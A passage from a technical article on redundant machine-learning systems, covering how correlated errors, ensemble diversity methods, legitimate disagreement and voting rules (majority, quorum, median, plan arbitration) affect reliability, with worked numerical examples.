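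Machida compares adding a second model with adding a second input, using two quantities. The first, α, is the share of the more reliable model's failures on which the other model also fails. The second, β, is the probability that a model which fails on one input also fails on a second input from the same scene. If each model fails with probability f, two equally reliable models given the same input both fail with probability αf, and one model given two inputs fails on both with probability βf. With f = 0.2, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.08. Two different models given two different inputs both fail with a probability of about 0.055. The values of f, α and β are invented, and the system counts as failed only if both outputs are wrong, which assumes that something can pick out the right one. A developer can measure α and β on test data before paying for a second model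 or a second camera.

### When a different model is a poor partner

A weaker model can help a stronger one if its errors are different enough. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a model of 82.9% accuracy and added only models below 77.5%, choosing at each step the one that helped most. The resulting ensemble reached 86.7%. But when they paired the ResNet-50 with much stronger models, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 89.0% in one case and from 88.3% to 87.5% in another, although error inconsistency was above 16% in both.

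Rosales and colleagues found that averaging models' scores worked better than majority voting. They trained 14 models of various architectures and tested all 364 possible groups of three on ImageNet. With majority voting and ties broken at random, most groups were less accurate than their own best member. Averaging did better because a model that strongly favours one answer can outweigh two that weakly favour another. Groups whose members disagreed more tended to gain less. On damaged pictures, the members' average accuracy predicted the gain better than either of the two diversity measures tested.

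Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) compared over 1,000 groups of four networks in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. Among groups whose members were about equally good, mixed architectures did slightly better than a single architecture. But the best groups contained the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. It therefore makes sense to find the strongest candidates first, then look for differences among them.

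These studies measure the accuracy of combinations that always give an answer. This probably understates how much diversity helps a voter that can abstain, since wrong answers that differ can't win the vote.

### The squared-error identity

All the methods so far change how a version is made, without directly controlling which errors it makes. Another approach rewards the versions for differing while they train. It goes back to an exact result for models that predict numbers, which Krogh and Vedelsby derived in 1994 in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*.

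Let f₁, …, f_N be the predictions of N models for one input, m their average and y the true value. The error of model i splits into two parts:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − m) + (m − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − m)² + 2(fᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)².

Now average over the N models. The differences fᵢ − m average to zero, because m is the mean, so the middle term disappears. Rearranging what is left gives

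(m − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − m)².

The squared error of the averaged prediction equals the models' mean squared error minus the spread of their predictions, measured as the mean squared distance from the average. Suppose two models predict 8 and 12 and the truth is 11. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, with a mean of 5. The average prediction is 10, and both models are 2 away from it, so the spread is 4. The squared error of the average prediction is 1, which equals 5 − 4.

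Since the spread can't be negative, the average is never worse than the typical member, but it can be worse than the best one. Here it only ties with the model that predicted 12. If the truth were 12, that model would have no error and the average would have a squared error of 4.

The spread doesn't involve y, so a developer can compute it on unlabelled inputs. Because the left-hand side can't be negative, the mean individual error is at least as large as the spread. In the example, a developer could tell from the predictions 8 and 12 alone that the mean squared error was at least 4. This bound assumes that there is a single true value. A small spread doesn't guarantee a small error, because the models may all be wrong in the same way.

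Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that networks should disagree as much as possible, as long as their individual errors don't grow. That condition is hard to meet. They trained five networks to fit a simple curve from 200 examples, holding back a different 40 from each. The averaged prediction was about as accurate as when every network used all 200, so the extra disagreement only made up for the lost data.

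### Negative correlation learning

Liu and Yao turned this idea into a training method in 1999. In *negative correlation learning*, the models train together, and each is rewarded for moving away from the average as well as for moving towards the truth. *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* shows that the method in effect exploits Krogh and Vedelsby's identity. In its simplest form, training minimises

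mean individual error − λ × spread,

where λ sets the size of the reward. By the identity, this is the same as

error of the average + (1 − λ) × spread.

With λ = 0, each model trains only for its own accuracy. With λ = 1, the spread cancels out, and training minimizes only the error of the average prediction. With λ above 1, the models can lower the total loss without limit by moving their predictions apart.

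Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that training models to minimise the error of their average works badly, even though that is the error the developer wants to reduce. If the truth is 11, predictions of 1 and 21 score as well as two predictions of 11, because both pairs average 11. For 1 and 21, the identity gives 0 = 100 − 100. Models can therefore develop large opposite errors that cancel on the training examples, which the paper calls collusion, but these errors cancel less exactly on new inputs. Collusion would be even worse for an N-version system, because a voter comparing 1 with 21 would find no agreement.

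Jeffares and colleagues looked for this effect in four regression datasets. As λ approached 1, the spread grew, often to well above the squared error of the average. Removing each model's constant offset, which leaves the average prediction unchanged, typically cut the spread by about half, so much of the apparent diversity came from one model always predicting too high and another always predicting too low. Dropping some of the models at random also did far more damage than it did after separate training. On ImageNet, groups trained for their joint error were less accurate than separately trained groups in all eight comparisons, by 4 to 14 points.

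### Why forced difference can harm strong classifiers

The identity applies to numerical predictions, where one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005) noted in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* that diversity had an exact formulation for regression but was not well understood for models that output class labels. Researchers have since extended the penalty to classifiers that output probabilities. In one extension, the gap between the models' mean loss and the loss of their averaged probabilities replaces the spread.

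Abe and colleagues trained 574 groups of classifiers with four penalties of this kind, each set to either encourage or discourage difference. Encouraging it improved accuracy in 73% of 86 groups of small networks. Among 134 groups of large networks, it reduced accuracy in 61% and made no significant difference in another 29%. On ImageNet, the combined accuracy of three medium-sized networks was 71.5% after ordinary training, 71.1% with a moderate reward for difference and 70.2% with a strong one. Discouraging difference maintained or improved accuracy in 74% of 149 groups of large networks.

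Abe and colleagues explain that rewarding difference can harm a group of strong classifiers because each is already right, and confident, on most inputs. Suppose two models each give "stop sign" a probability of 0.98 for a picture of a stop sign. There is almost no room above 0.98, so they can differ much only if one becomes less sure. If one drops to 0.6, the average falls to 0.79. The reward would be harmless if it affected only inputs the models would otherwise get wrong, but there is no way to tell during training which new inputs those will be. Abe and colleagues found that a group trained without the reward would have correctly classified most of the test pictures on which the reward drove the models furthest apart.

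Small networks make more errors and are less often certain, so they have more to gain from differing. If this account is right, large networks that predict numbers should avoid the harm, because their errors can cancel, and Abe and colleagues found that groups of such networks could benefit. Classifiers trained to avoid near-certain predictions also suffered less. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, describe diversity in regression as the inverse of regularisation, which limits how flexibly a model fits its data. The extra flexibility from diversity would help models that are too simple for the task, but could lead models that already fit their training data to overfit.

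If the reward makes one version wrong when all three would have been right, a majority vote is still correct, but a second error would leave no correct majority. With a quorum of three, the voter abstains after the first error.

The evidence against these methods is strongest when the reward is large and applies to the models' outputs. Rosales and colleagues also found that rewarding different predictions did not make three ResNet-50s more resistant to damaged pictures, and that larger rewards stopped the networks from learning. But using a weighted average of the group's error and each model's own error as the loss did help on three of the four kinds of damage. *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles* (2026) reports better results from rewarding differences in the features that networks extract from a signal before making a prediction. Two networks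 can use different features and still give the same correct answer, so this reward need not force either of them into error. Rosales and colleagues similarly rewarded networks for relying on different pixels, but training was unstable and accuracy never exceeded 63.7%.

Researchers are now trying the approach on language models. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trains the models one after another, rewarding each for differing from the ensemble, because training them all together can collapse. For image classifiers, at least, choosing different architectures and training them separately has worked better. In the comparison by Rosales and colleagues, a group built this way was 78.2% accurate, against 76.1% for three ResNet-50s trained to predict differently. Its predictions were also more varied on the pictures that the models got wrong.

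## When models disagree and none is wrong

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues scored each model against one label per picture, so whenever two models gave different labels, at least one counted as wrong. Many tasks accept a set of outputs for the same input, such as every distance within half a metre of the true one. Versions disagree legitimately when their outputs differ but all belong to this set. The voter receives the outputs but not the set, so it may be unable to distinguish a legitimate disagreement from an error.

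### Six kinds of legitimate disagreement

The simplest kind of legitimate disagreement is between numerical estimates that are each within the permitted error. If a task allows an error of 0.5 metres and the car ahead is 42 metres away, estimates of 41.5 and 42.5 metres are both correct, although they are 1 metre apart.

A task can also have several acceptable answers. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a textbook chapter on software fault tolerance, gives the example of finding the roots of an equation. x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has the roots 2 and 3, and a program asked for one root may return either. Even a single algorithm can find different roots from different starting points. Actions can differ in the same way. A car can often pass a fallen branch on either side, but averaging the two actions would steer it into the branch.

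Some inputs are ambiguous. If twenty people look at a handwritten digit and eleven read it as a 1 while nine read it as a 7, a model that answers 7 agrees with almost half of them.

Models that write text often express the same meaning in different words. "The train leaves at 6 pm" and "Departure is at 18:00" give a traveller the same information, but a voter that compares characters will count them as a disagreement.

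Sometimes the training data don't settle which prediction is right. Suppose a bank trains two models on the same records to predict who will repay a loan. Tested on 1,000 past applicants, each model makes 100 wrong predictions, but only 70 of these are for the same people. The models therefore disagree on 60 applicants, and their equal accuracy gives the bank no reason to prefer either one. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes earlier work on this effect under the name *predictive multiplicity*. Changing the random seed is enough to produce it, as in the pairs of ResNet-50s that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested.

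Whether such a disagreement is legitimate depends on what the task requires. For a new applicant with a high income and no credit history, the records may support predicting either repayment or default. One of those predictions will turn out to be wrong, but the version that made it has failed only if the task requires matching the outcome, rather than making a reasonable prediction from the available records.

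No later outcome can settle a contested value judgement. If two models are asked whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, one may give more weight to clean air and the other to the cost for poorer commuters. Sasahara and colleagues contrast such questions with factual ones, such as whether two drugs interact, which have a true answer. They warn that a system that treats a contested issue as settled can hide legitimate disagreement from its users, and argue that an AI system shouldn't decide alone which questions are contested.

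### The consistent comparison problem

A tolerance handles numerical differences only if they are still small when they reach the voter. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that small differences can grow into completely different outputs when a program compares a computed number with a threshold and acts on the result.

Suppose a boiler controller has to open a relief valve if the pressure is above 100 and otherwise adjust the burner. The true pressure is 100, and the specification allows an error of 0.2. One version computes 99.9 and sets the burner to 60%. Another computes 100.1 and opens the valve. Both estimates are within the allowed error and both versions acted as specified, but the voter now has to compare a burner setting with a valve command, and no tolerance on the final outputs can make those match.

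With three versions and one threshold, at least two versions take the same branch, and either action should be acceptable so close to the threshold. But if those two versions then compare another quantity with a second threshold, they may take different branches there. The voter then has three different outputs, all acceptable, and abstains, whereas a single version would have kept the boiler running.

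Rounding the numbers before the comparison doesn't solve the problem. If each version rounds to the nearest whole number, 99.9 and 100.1 both become 100, and both versions adjust the burner. But 100.4 becomes 100 and 100.6 becomes 101, so two estimates that are just as close together lead to different actions. Treating every value within 0.5 of the threshold as equal to it also moves the boundary to 100.5, and in general a tolerance of δ around a threshold C only moves the problem to C + δ.

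No other fixed rule can work either if each version applies it to its own number without knowing the others'. Suppose a rule gave the same result for any two numbers that differ by 0.2 or less. Then 99.9 and 100.1 would get the same result, as would 100.1 and 100.3, and so on in both directions. Every pressure would get the same result, and the controller could no longer distinguish 20 from 200. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* gives the formal theorem, from Brilliant and colleagues, for numbers stored in a fixed number of bits. The only rule that always works turns every number into the same constant. The versions could instead agree on one estimate before the comparison, but they would then have to communicate during the computation.

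How long the disagreement lasts depends on what the versions store. If they compute each output from the current inputs alone, it ends once the pressure moves away from the threshold. An aircraft's flight mode may depend on its height above the ground, and versions that briefly choose different modes will soon agree again if they keep measuring the height. But if one version classifies a sensor as failed and permanently ignores it, while another keeps using it, the two may disagree indefinitely although neither is faulty.

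The same problem arises with trained models whenever a system acts on a threshold. If a car brakes when the gap ahead falls below 30 metres, sound estimates of 29.8 and 30.3 metres lead to different actions. This happens more often with trained models because their estimates usually differ by much more than the rounding errors of conventional programs. If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 200, two estimates 0.2 apart fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 100 about 0.1% of the time, and two estimates 5 apart do so about 2.5% of the time.

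Knight and Leveson tried to keep such differences out of their experiment by giving every programmer the same function for comparing numbers. Ron and colleagues gave their coding agents the same specification and a version of this function, but some programs still disagreed over angles. The function treats two numbers as equal if they differ by a small fraction of their size. A program can test an angle by checking whether its inner side, which is at most 180 degrees, is below 180 minus some margin. It can instead check whether the outer side, which is 360 degrees minus the inner one, is above 180 plus the margin. In exact arithmetic, the two tests give the same answer.

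With a margin of 60 degrees, a tolerance of 1% is unrealistically large but makes the effect easy to see. For an inner angle of 118.5 degrees, the first test compares 118.5 with 120. The difference is 1.5 and 1% of 120 is 1.2, so the angle counts as smaller and passes. The second test compares 241.5 with 240. The difference is again 1.5, but 1% of 240 is 2.4, so the two numbers count as equal and the angle doesn't pass.

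Ron and colleagues attribute these mismatches to the specification, which doesn't make clear which angle to use. Their experiment still counted any difference from the reference program as a failure, and the reference used the inner angle. If the reference had used the outer angle, the programs that failed on these inputs would have passed.

### When a disagreement proves an error

When exactly one output is right, any disagreement between two models means that at least one of them is wrong. Developers can then use disagreement to estimate error without any labels, because the two models' error rates must add up to at least the rate at which they disagree.

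Yang and Wang (2026), cited by Sasahara and colleagues, found that pairs of comparably accurate frontier models disagreed on 16 to 38% of multiple-choice questions. If every question has exactly one right option, two models that disagree on 38% of them must have an average error rate of at least 19%. But suppose 10 of those 38 percentage points come from questions with two defensible options. Then only the other 28 points must involve an error, and the minimum average error rate falls to 14%.

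More generally, if a task accepts k different outputs and the versions produce m different outputs, where m is greater than k, at least m − k of them are wrong. If two routes are acceptable and five versions propose five different routes, at least three are wrong, but two different routes don't prove that either is wrong. For numbers with a permitted error of e, two outputs prove that at least one is wrong only if they differ by more than 2e. In the distance example, estimates more than 1 metre apart can't both be correct.

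Agreement doesn't prove that the outputs are right, even when only one answer is correct. If the only possible outputs are yes and no, any two wrong versions must agree. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) therefore treats agreement and correctness separately in its model of voting.

To use the rule, a designer has to know how many outputs the task accepts, and the specification may not make this clear. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. Comparing the programs revealed seven faults, five that each appeared in only one version and two that each appeared in two. All seven came from omissions and ambiguities in the written requirements. The project counted them as program faults, but a programmer who follows one of two possible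 readings hasn't broken the requirement. The disagreements were useful because they showed where the requirements needed correcting.

### How often accurate models split

Even when a question has one right answer, a split among the versions is only weak evidence that the majority is wrong. Sasahara and colleagues consider K models that answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with probability p of being right and q = 1 − p of being wrong. They all agree only if all are right or all are wrong, so

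P(any disagreement) = 1 − p^K − q^K.

If five models are each 95% accurate and make errors independently, the probability that all five are right is 0.95⁵ = 0.774, and the probability that all five are wrong is negligible. The models therefore disagree on about 23% of inputs, but the majority is wrong on only about 0.12%.

| Votes | Share of inputs | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
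| 5–0 | 77.4% | Almost 100% |
| 4–1 | 20.4% | 99.99% |
| 3–2 | 2.3% | 95% |

If the system raised an alarm at every split, the majority would be right about 99.5% of the time. A 3–2 majority is much less reliable, because the two dissenting votes cancel two of the majority's and the result is only as reliable as one model's answer.

Sasahara and colleagues call a split *visible dissent* only if each side has at least two votes, because a lone dissenting vote may be just an error by one model. With five models at 95% accuracy, visible dissent occurs on 2.3% of inputs, compared with 23% for any disagreement. It becomes common in larger groups. Among 20 models with 90% accuracy, it occurs on about 61% of inputs, although the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. For models with accuracy below 80%, there is always a group size at which visible dissent is at least as likely as a correct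 majority. At 70% accuracy, this first happens with 14 models.

In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida measured the same drawback on handwritten digits and traffic signs. The paper defines the *certainty of accurate prediction* as the share of test inputs that every version classifies correctly. Adding a version can never raise this share, and lowers it whenever the new version misclassifies an input that all the others got right. In the five-model example, the share falls from 95% for one model to 77.4% for all five. The extra versions make the vote more reliable, but more of its correct answers are not unanimous.

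Real models may split less often than the formula predicts, which isn't necessarily a good sign. One possible reason is that questions differ in difficulty. If five models are always right on half the questions and 90% accurate on the rest, their average accuracy is still 95%, but they split on 20.5% of questions instead of 22.6%. Models that share errors may also split less, because they are often wrong together. Sasahara and colleagues propose adjusting for difficulty and unequal accuracy, then treating any remaining shortfall in splits as evidence of dependence. On tasks with several acceptable answers, this check could miss dependence, because legitimate disagreement adds splits that may offset those lost to shared errors.

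### Telling legitimate disagreement from error

The votes alone can't show whether a disagreement is legitimate. Suppose each picture in one set has two correct labels, and each model picks one of them at random. Each picture in another set has only one correct label, but the models can only guess between it and a wrong one. Five models will split 3–2 on about 62.5% of the pictures in both sets, so a designer needs other evidence to tell the sets apart.

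Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, found that models did not disagree more on questions that allowed more answers. They asked 16 language models to interpret each of 15 invented psychotherapy cases, seven of which a psychotherapist had written to allow genuinely different readings. The models' disagreement depended on the clinical content of a case, not on how open it was to interpretation.

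The interpretations also varied much less than you might expect from the number of models. Vega-Barbas and colleagues used a score that would be 1 if all 16 texts had the same meaning and 16 if they had nothing in common. The average was 1.69, compared with 1.43 for repeated runs of a single model. So models may largely agree on a question that has several defensible answers, and their agreement doesn't show that the other answers are wrong.

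One kind of outside evidence is several human labels for each input. Three labels are too few, because if there are two possible labels and people independently mislabel a clear picture 10% of the time, three people will disagree on 27% of clear pictures. With ten labels, the developer could call a picture ambiguous if at least three people choose the less common label. This rule would catch 89% of pictures on which people are evenly divided and wrongly include about 7% of clear ones. The developer could then accept either label on the ambiguous pictures and count a version as wrong only if it gives some other label.

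Unclear labelling instructions can lead annotators to agree on the wrong label, as with the person pushing a bicycle, but they can also make annotators disagree about a clear picture. The developer should therefore reread the instructions before deciding that a picture is ambiguous.

An expert can judge outputs that are too complex for a fixed list of labels. The expert should see each output separately, without knowing which model produced it, and decide whether it is acceptable. Asking which output is better would produce a winner even if both were fine or both were wrong. Including some cases on which the models agreed can also help, since shared errors cause no disagreement.

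Experts may disagree too. Four therapists rated the cases used by Vega-Barbas and colleagues for plausibility and for whether they contained enough information. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.033 for plausibility and −0.127 for sufficiency. The researchers deliberately chose therapists with different approaches, and 15 cases are too few for a precise estimate. Still, a single expert's verdict on such material could depend heavily on who the expert is.

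Developers can retrain a version with different random seeds to estimate the difficulty function. The same runs show whether the version's answer to a disputed input depends on chance. If one version labels a figure a pedestrian in 20 runs out of 20 and another labels it a cyclist in 19 out of 20, the difference probably comes from their data or design. If both versions switch between the two labels from run to run, their answers depend on the seed. Neither result shows which label is right, so the developer has to compare the versions' labels with human ones.

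| | People agree on the label | People split between two labels |
|---|---|---|
| The model always gives the same answer | Probably a systematic error if its answer differs from theirs | Probably legitimate if it gives either label |
| The model's answer changes with the seed | Probably a gap in the training data, with an error in some runs | Probably an ambiguous input |

An ambiguous input can look clear when retrained copies of a model all agree on it. Suppose 11 of 20 people read a digit as a 1 and the other nine read it as a 7. If the training set stores only the majority label for such digits, every retrained model may confidently answer 1. A version trained on labels from the other nine people may answer 7 just as consistently.

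## Voting rules for labels, numbers and actions

A voter applies a rule that the designer chose before seeing the outputs. The errors that get through depend on the rule and on whether the versions produce labels, numbers or actions.

### Rules for labels

Suppose five models classify a speed-limit sign. Two output 80, and the others output 60, 50 and 30. A voter that requires unanimity or a majority abstains, while one that picks the most common label returns 80.

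| Rule | What the voter does | Disagreement it accepts | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Returns a label only if every version gives it | None | One that all versions share |
| Majority | Returns a label that more than half the versions give | Dissent by fewer than half | One that more than half share |
| Plurality | Returns the most common label | Any split with a single leader | One shared by the largest group, which may be only two versions |
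| m-of-N quorum | Returns a label that at least m of the N versions give | Dissent by up to N − m versions | One that m versions share |
| Weighted vote | Adds up the weights behind each label and returns the label with the largest total | Dissent by versions with little weight | One made by a few heavily weighted versions, or by a single one |
| Sets of acceptable labels | Takes a list of plausible labels from each version and returns a label that is on enough lists | Different readings of an ambiguous input | A wrong label that is on enough lists |

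Plurality voting needs a rule for ties. *The Voting Farm* (2016), a documented library of voting routines, requires at least two matching outputs and settles a tie in favour of the group that comes first in the list. If the votes are 80, 80, 60, 60 and 50, it returns 80, but it would return 60 if the 60s were listed first. Abstaining on ties avoids this dependence on order.

A weighted vote gives more accurate versions more weight. If versions err independently on a task with two equally likely labels, the best weight for a version with accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). For accuracies of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.8, the weights are 2.94, 1.39 and 1.39. The two weaker versions have a combined weight of 2.77, so they can never outvote the strongest one. Adding a third version with accuracy 0.8 would make this possible, because the three weaker versions would have a combined weight of 4.16. The weights are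 valid only in conditions like those in which the developer measured the accuracies. For example, if the strongest version fails in snow, its large weight makes the vote worse there.

For ambiguous inputs, each version can return a set of acceptable labels. Suppose one version lists 1 and 7 for a handwritten digit, another lists only 1 and a third only 7. Each digit is on two lists, so with a quorum of two the voter can return either. But a version that lists all ten digits supports every answer, so the designer has to limit how many labels a version can list. A simpler method is to group equivalent labels. If a car only needs to keep its distance, the voter can treat "van" and "lorry" as the same answer, but not if the car has to judge whether the vehicle ahead will fit under a bridge.

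### A quorum of two or a majority

Gujarati and colleagues compared a quorum of two with a majority in a mathematical model of systems with up to 64 versions. They started from measurements of how a neural network's accuracy falls as permanent faults build up in the hardware that runs it. For a speech recognition task, they fitted accuracy with the curve 77.4% × e^(−0.11x), where x is the number of faults.

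The model divides each version into a part that is identical in all versions and a part that differs. The version's reliability is a weighted geometric mean of the two parts' reliabilities, with weights that represent how diverse the versions are. A hardware fault can make the identical parts fail together if the versions run one after another, but the model treats those failures as independent if the versions run concurrently.

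With a quorum of two and 50% diversity, adding versions always made the system more reliable, but with a majority it helped only up to a certain number of faults. On the fitted curve, a single version's accuracy drops below half after about four faults. Beyond that point, adding independent versions makes a majority vote less accurate, although the chance that at least two versions are correct always rises.

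However, two correct versions are useful only if the voter can recognise them, so the comparison in effect assumes that wrong versions don't agree with each other. Suppose five independent versions each have an accuracy of 0.75 on a yes-or-no task. At least two are right on 98.4% of inputs, and at least three are right on 89.6%. But on 35% of inputs, both "yes" and "no" get at least two votes, so a voter with a quorum of two needs another rule to choose between them. If it picks the larger group, it is taking a majority vote and is right on 89.6% of inputs.

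The chance that at least two versions accidentally agree on a wrong label falls with the number of labels and rises with the number of versions. Among 32 versions with an accuracy of 77.4%, about seven are wrong on a typical input. If those seven answers are spread at random over nine wrong labels, at least two of them match 96% of the time. A plurality vote would still usually return the right label, because about 25 versions give it. A shared fault that leads most versions to the same wrong label is a greater danger.

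The model's assumption of independent failures is also optimistic. In the concurrent case, it treats even errors that occur without a hardware fault as independent across versions, although these errors come from training and tend to occur on the same difficult inputs. Gujarati and colleagues leave open whether their division into identical and differing parts holds in practice and whether developers can achieve that much diversity.

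### Rules for numbers

For numbers, a voter can group outputs that lie within a set tolerance of one another and accept a group that reaches a quorum. If each estimate may be off by up to 0.5 metres, a tolerance of 1 metre never causes a false alarm. But it also counts an estimate that is 1.5 metres off as agreeing with one that is 0.5 metres off in the same direction.

Agreement within a tolerance isn't transitive. If three models output 10.0, 10.4 and 10.8 and the tolerance is 0.5, the middle output agrees with both of the others, but they don't agree with each other. If every pair in a group has to agree, there are two overlapping majorities, 10.0 with 10.4 and 10.4 with 10.8.

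*The Voting Farm* defines groups in this way, but its majority routine compares each output only with the first member of a group. The result therefore depends on the order of the versions. The voter returns whichever of 10.0, 10.4 and 10.8 comes first. A group that starts with 10.0 includes 10.4 but not 10.8, while a group that starts with 10.4 includes all three outputs.

Putting every chain of neighbouring outputs into one group would remove the dependence on order, but a group could then span any range. The outputs 10.0, 10.4, 10.8, 11.2 and 11.6 would all count as agreeing, although the lowest and highest are 1.6 apart. It is better to count how many neighbours each output has within the tolerance and return the output with the most. With the outputs 10.0, 10.4 and 10.8, for example, 10.4 has two neighbours and the others have one each, so the voter returns 10.4 whatever the order.

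The median, or middle value, doesn't need a tolerance. If at most one of three versions is wrong, the median is either a correct output or lies between two correct ones, so it is correct as long as the acceptable values form a single unbroken range. It is also correct when two versions err in opposite directions. For example, if the correct value is 42 and the versions return 10, 42 and 80, the median is 42. The median can fail when two versions are too high or two are too low. It also never abstains, so in the example the voter would return 42 with no sign that the versions disagreed widely. To prevent this, the designer can have the voter abstain unless another output lies within the tolerance of the median. For outputs without a natural order, such as points on a map, the library removes the two that are farthest apart and repeats this until one is left.

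Averaging suits outputs that are all roughly right, such as several readings of the same pixel, but a single bad value can ruin it. The average of 10.0, 10.4 and 80 is 33.5. *The Voting Farm* also describes a weighted average that gives less weight to outliers. Each output gets the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + Dᵢ / a),

where Dᵢ is the product of its squared distances from all the other outputs and a is a scaling constant. With a = 1, the result for the same three outputs is about 10.2.

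The library's code doesn't follow this formula, though. When it computes a version's weight, its loop over the other outputs stops at that version's own position in the list, so it weights the first version without comparing it with any other. If the first version outputs 80, the code gives it a weight of 0.5 and the other two almost none, and the voter returns about 79.8.

### Choosing a whole plan

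Actions need a different rule. In the example of the fallen branch, the median is no safer than the average. Suppose one planner steers 2 metres to the left and another steers 2 metres to the right, both at constant speed, while a third brakes without steering. All three plans are safe, but the median steering is zero. If the voter decides on speed separately, constant speed wins by two to one. The combined plan is to drive straight at the branch without braking, which no planner proposed.

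The voter therefore has to return one complete plan. If it chooses several times a second, it should also avoid switching back and forth between left and right, because that could take the car into the branch too. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes an arbitrator that selects among several driving channels. Unless its rules call for another channel, it keeps the current one while that channel's safety score is above a danger threshold, and uses an escape trajectory if the score isn't. The danger threshold is lower than the level at which a channel counts as safe, so a small dip in the score doesn't trigger the escape.

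Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has a scheme that avoids comparing plans altogether. Its chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, point out that a majority isn't defined when three systems each predict where the lane runs. They propose giving the three systems different jobs:

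1. The primary predicts the lane.
2. The guardian judges whether the primary's prediction is valid.
3. If it is, the system uses the primary's prediction. If not, it uses the prediction of the fallback.

The primary and the fallback can give different valid answers without causing an alarm, because the system never compares them. For a yes-or-no decision, the scheme is the same as a two-of-three vote. In Mobileye's braking example, a camera is the primary, a radar is the guardian and a laser scanner is the fallback. If the camera and the radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, the laser scanner's answer must match one of theirs, which makes a majority.

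Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state that if each system fails independently with a probability of at most ε, the whole scheme's error is of the order of ε². To see why, suppose all three fail with probability exactly ε. The scheme fails in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability ε².
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
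- The primary is right, the guardian wrongly rejects it and the fallback is wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).

The sum is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as the failure probability of Lyons and Vanderkulk's three-way vote. The scheme is just as vulnerable to inputs that are difficult for all three systems.

The guardian also needs a definition of "valid". A lane has a true position, but Mobileye notes that two people may disagree about whether a car should yield at an intersection. A driving decision can therefore be wrong only by some agreed standard. Mobileye's own standard, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, calculates safe distances using worst-case assumptions about what other road users might do. A guardian could check any plan against such rules without deciding which plan is best.

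Similar designs are common. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes one by Kopetz that has a primary driving system, a monitor, a fallback and a separate decision system. *Mosaic* (2026) checks trajectories from a learned planner and a rule-based planner, uses estimated cost to choose among those that pass, and stops the car if none pass.

Such a check misses any danger that its rules leave out. *SafetyNet* (2021) combined a learned planner with a fallback layer that didn't limit how close the car could get to the edge of its lane. In one case, the learned planner had already brought the car close to the edge when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory couldn't keep a comfortable distance.

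### Setting the quorum and tolerance by cost

A stricter rule lets fewer wrong outputs through but abstains more often. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* measured this with pairs of small neural networks on 10,000 handwritten digits. The system returned a label if both networks agreed on it and "undecided" otherwise.

| System | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
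| Best single network | 9,961 | 39 | 0 |
| Two convolutional networks with different numerical precision | 9,946 | 24 | 30 |
| A convolutional network and a fully connected one | 9,831 | 17 | 152 |

The pair with different architectures had the fewest wrong outputs but was undecided five times as often as the similar pair. Most of these abstentions were unnecessary. The individual error rates imply that the convolutional network was right on 127 of the 152 undecided images, the other network was right on 18, and both were wrong on seven.

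Whether the extra abstentions are worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong output is than an abstention. Compared with the best single network, the similar pair prevents 15 wrong outputs and adds 30 abstentions, so it is better if a wrong output is more than twice as bad as an abstention. The mixed pair prevents seven more wrong outputs than the similar pair but adds another 122 abstentions, so it is the better pair only if a wrong output is more than about 17 times as bad as an abstention.

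An abstention is a false alarm if the output would have been right. False alarms can have a cost of their own, because operators who see too many learn to ignore them. Let W be the cost of a wrong output, A the cost of any abstention and F the extra cost of a false alarm. If the voter's output is wrong with probability q, returning it costs qW on average and abstaining costs A + (1 − q)F. The voter should therefore abstain when

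q > (A + F) / (W + F).

To choose a quorum, the designer estimates q for each way the votes can split. For the five independent versions with 95% accuracy in the previous section, a 3–2 majority is wrong 5% of the time and a 4–1 majority about once in 6,860 times. If false alarms do no extra harm, a quorum of three is best when a wrong output is less than 20 times as harmful as an abstention, and a quorum of four is best when it is between 20 and 6,860 times as harmful. Real versions share errors, so the designer should measure how often each split is wrong on labelled data instead of calculating it from the average accuracy.

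The developer can use the same rule to choose the tolerance. Suppose two models estimate distances, and the developer tries four tolerances on 10,000 labelled inputs. The counts below are invented. An abstention has a penalty of 1, and a false alarm adds 1 more. The last two columns give the total penalty under two different penalties for a wrong output.

| Tolerance | Wrong outputs | False alarms | Other abstentions | Total if W = 100 | Total if W = 300 |
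|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 | 1,500 | 100 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| 1.5 m | 5 | 320 | 95 | 1,235 | 2,235 |
| 2 m | 10 | 40 | 90 | 1,170 | 3,170 |
| 3 m | 20 | 0 | 80 | 2,080 | 6,080 |

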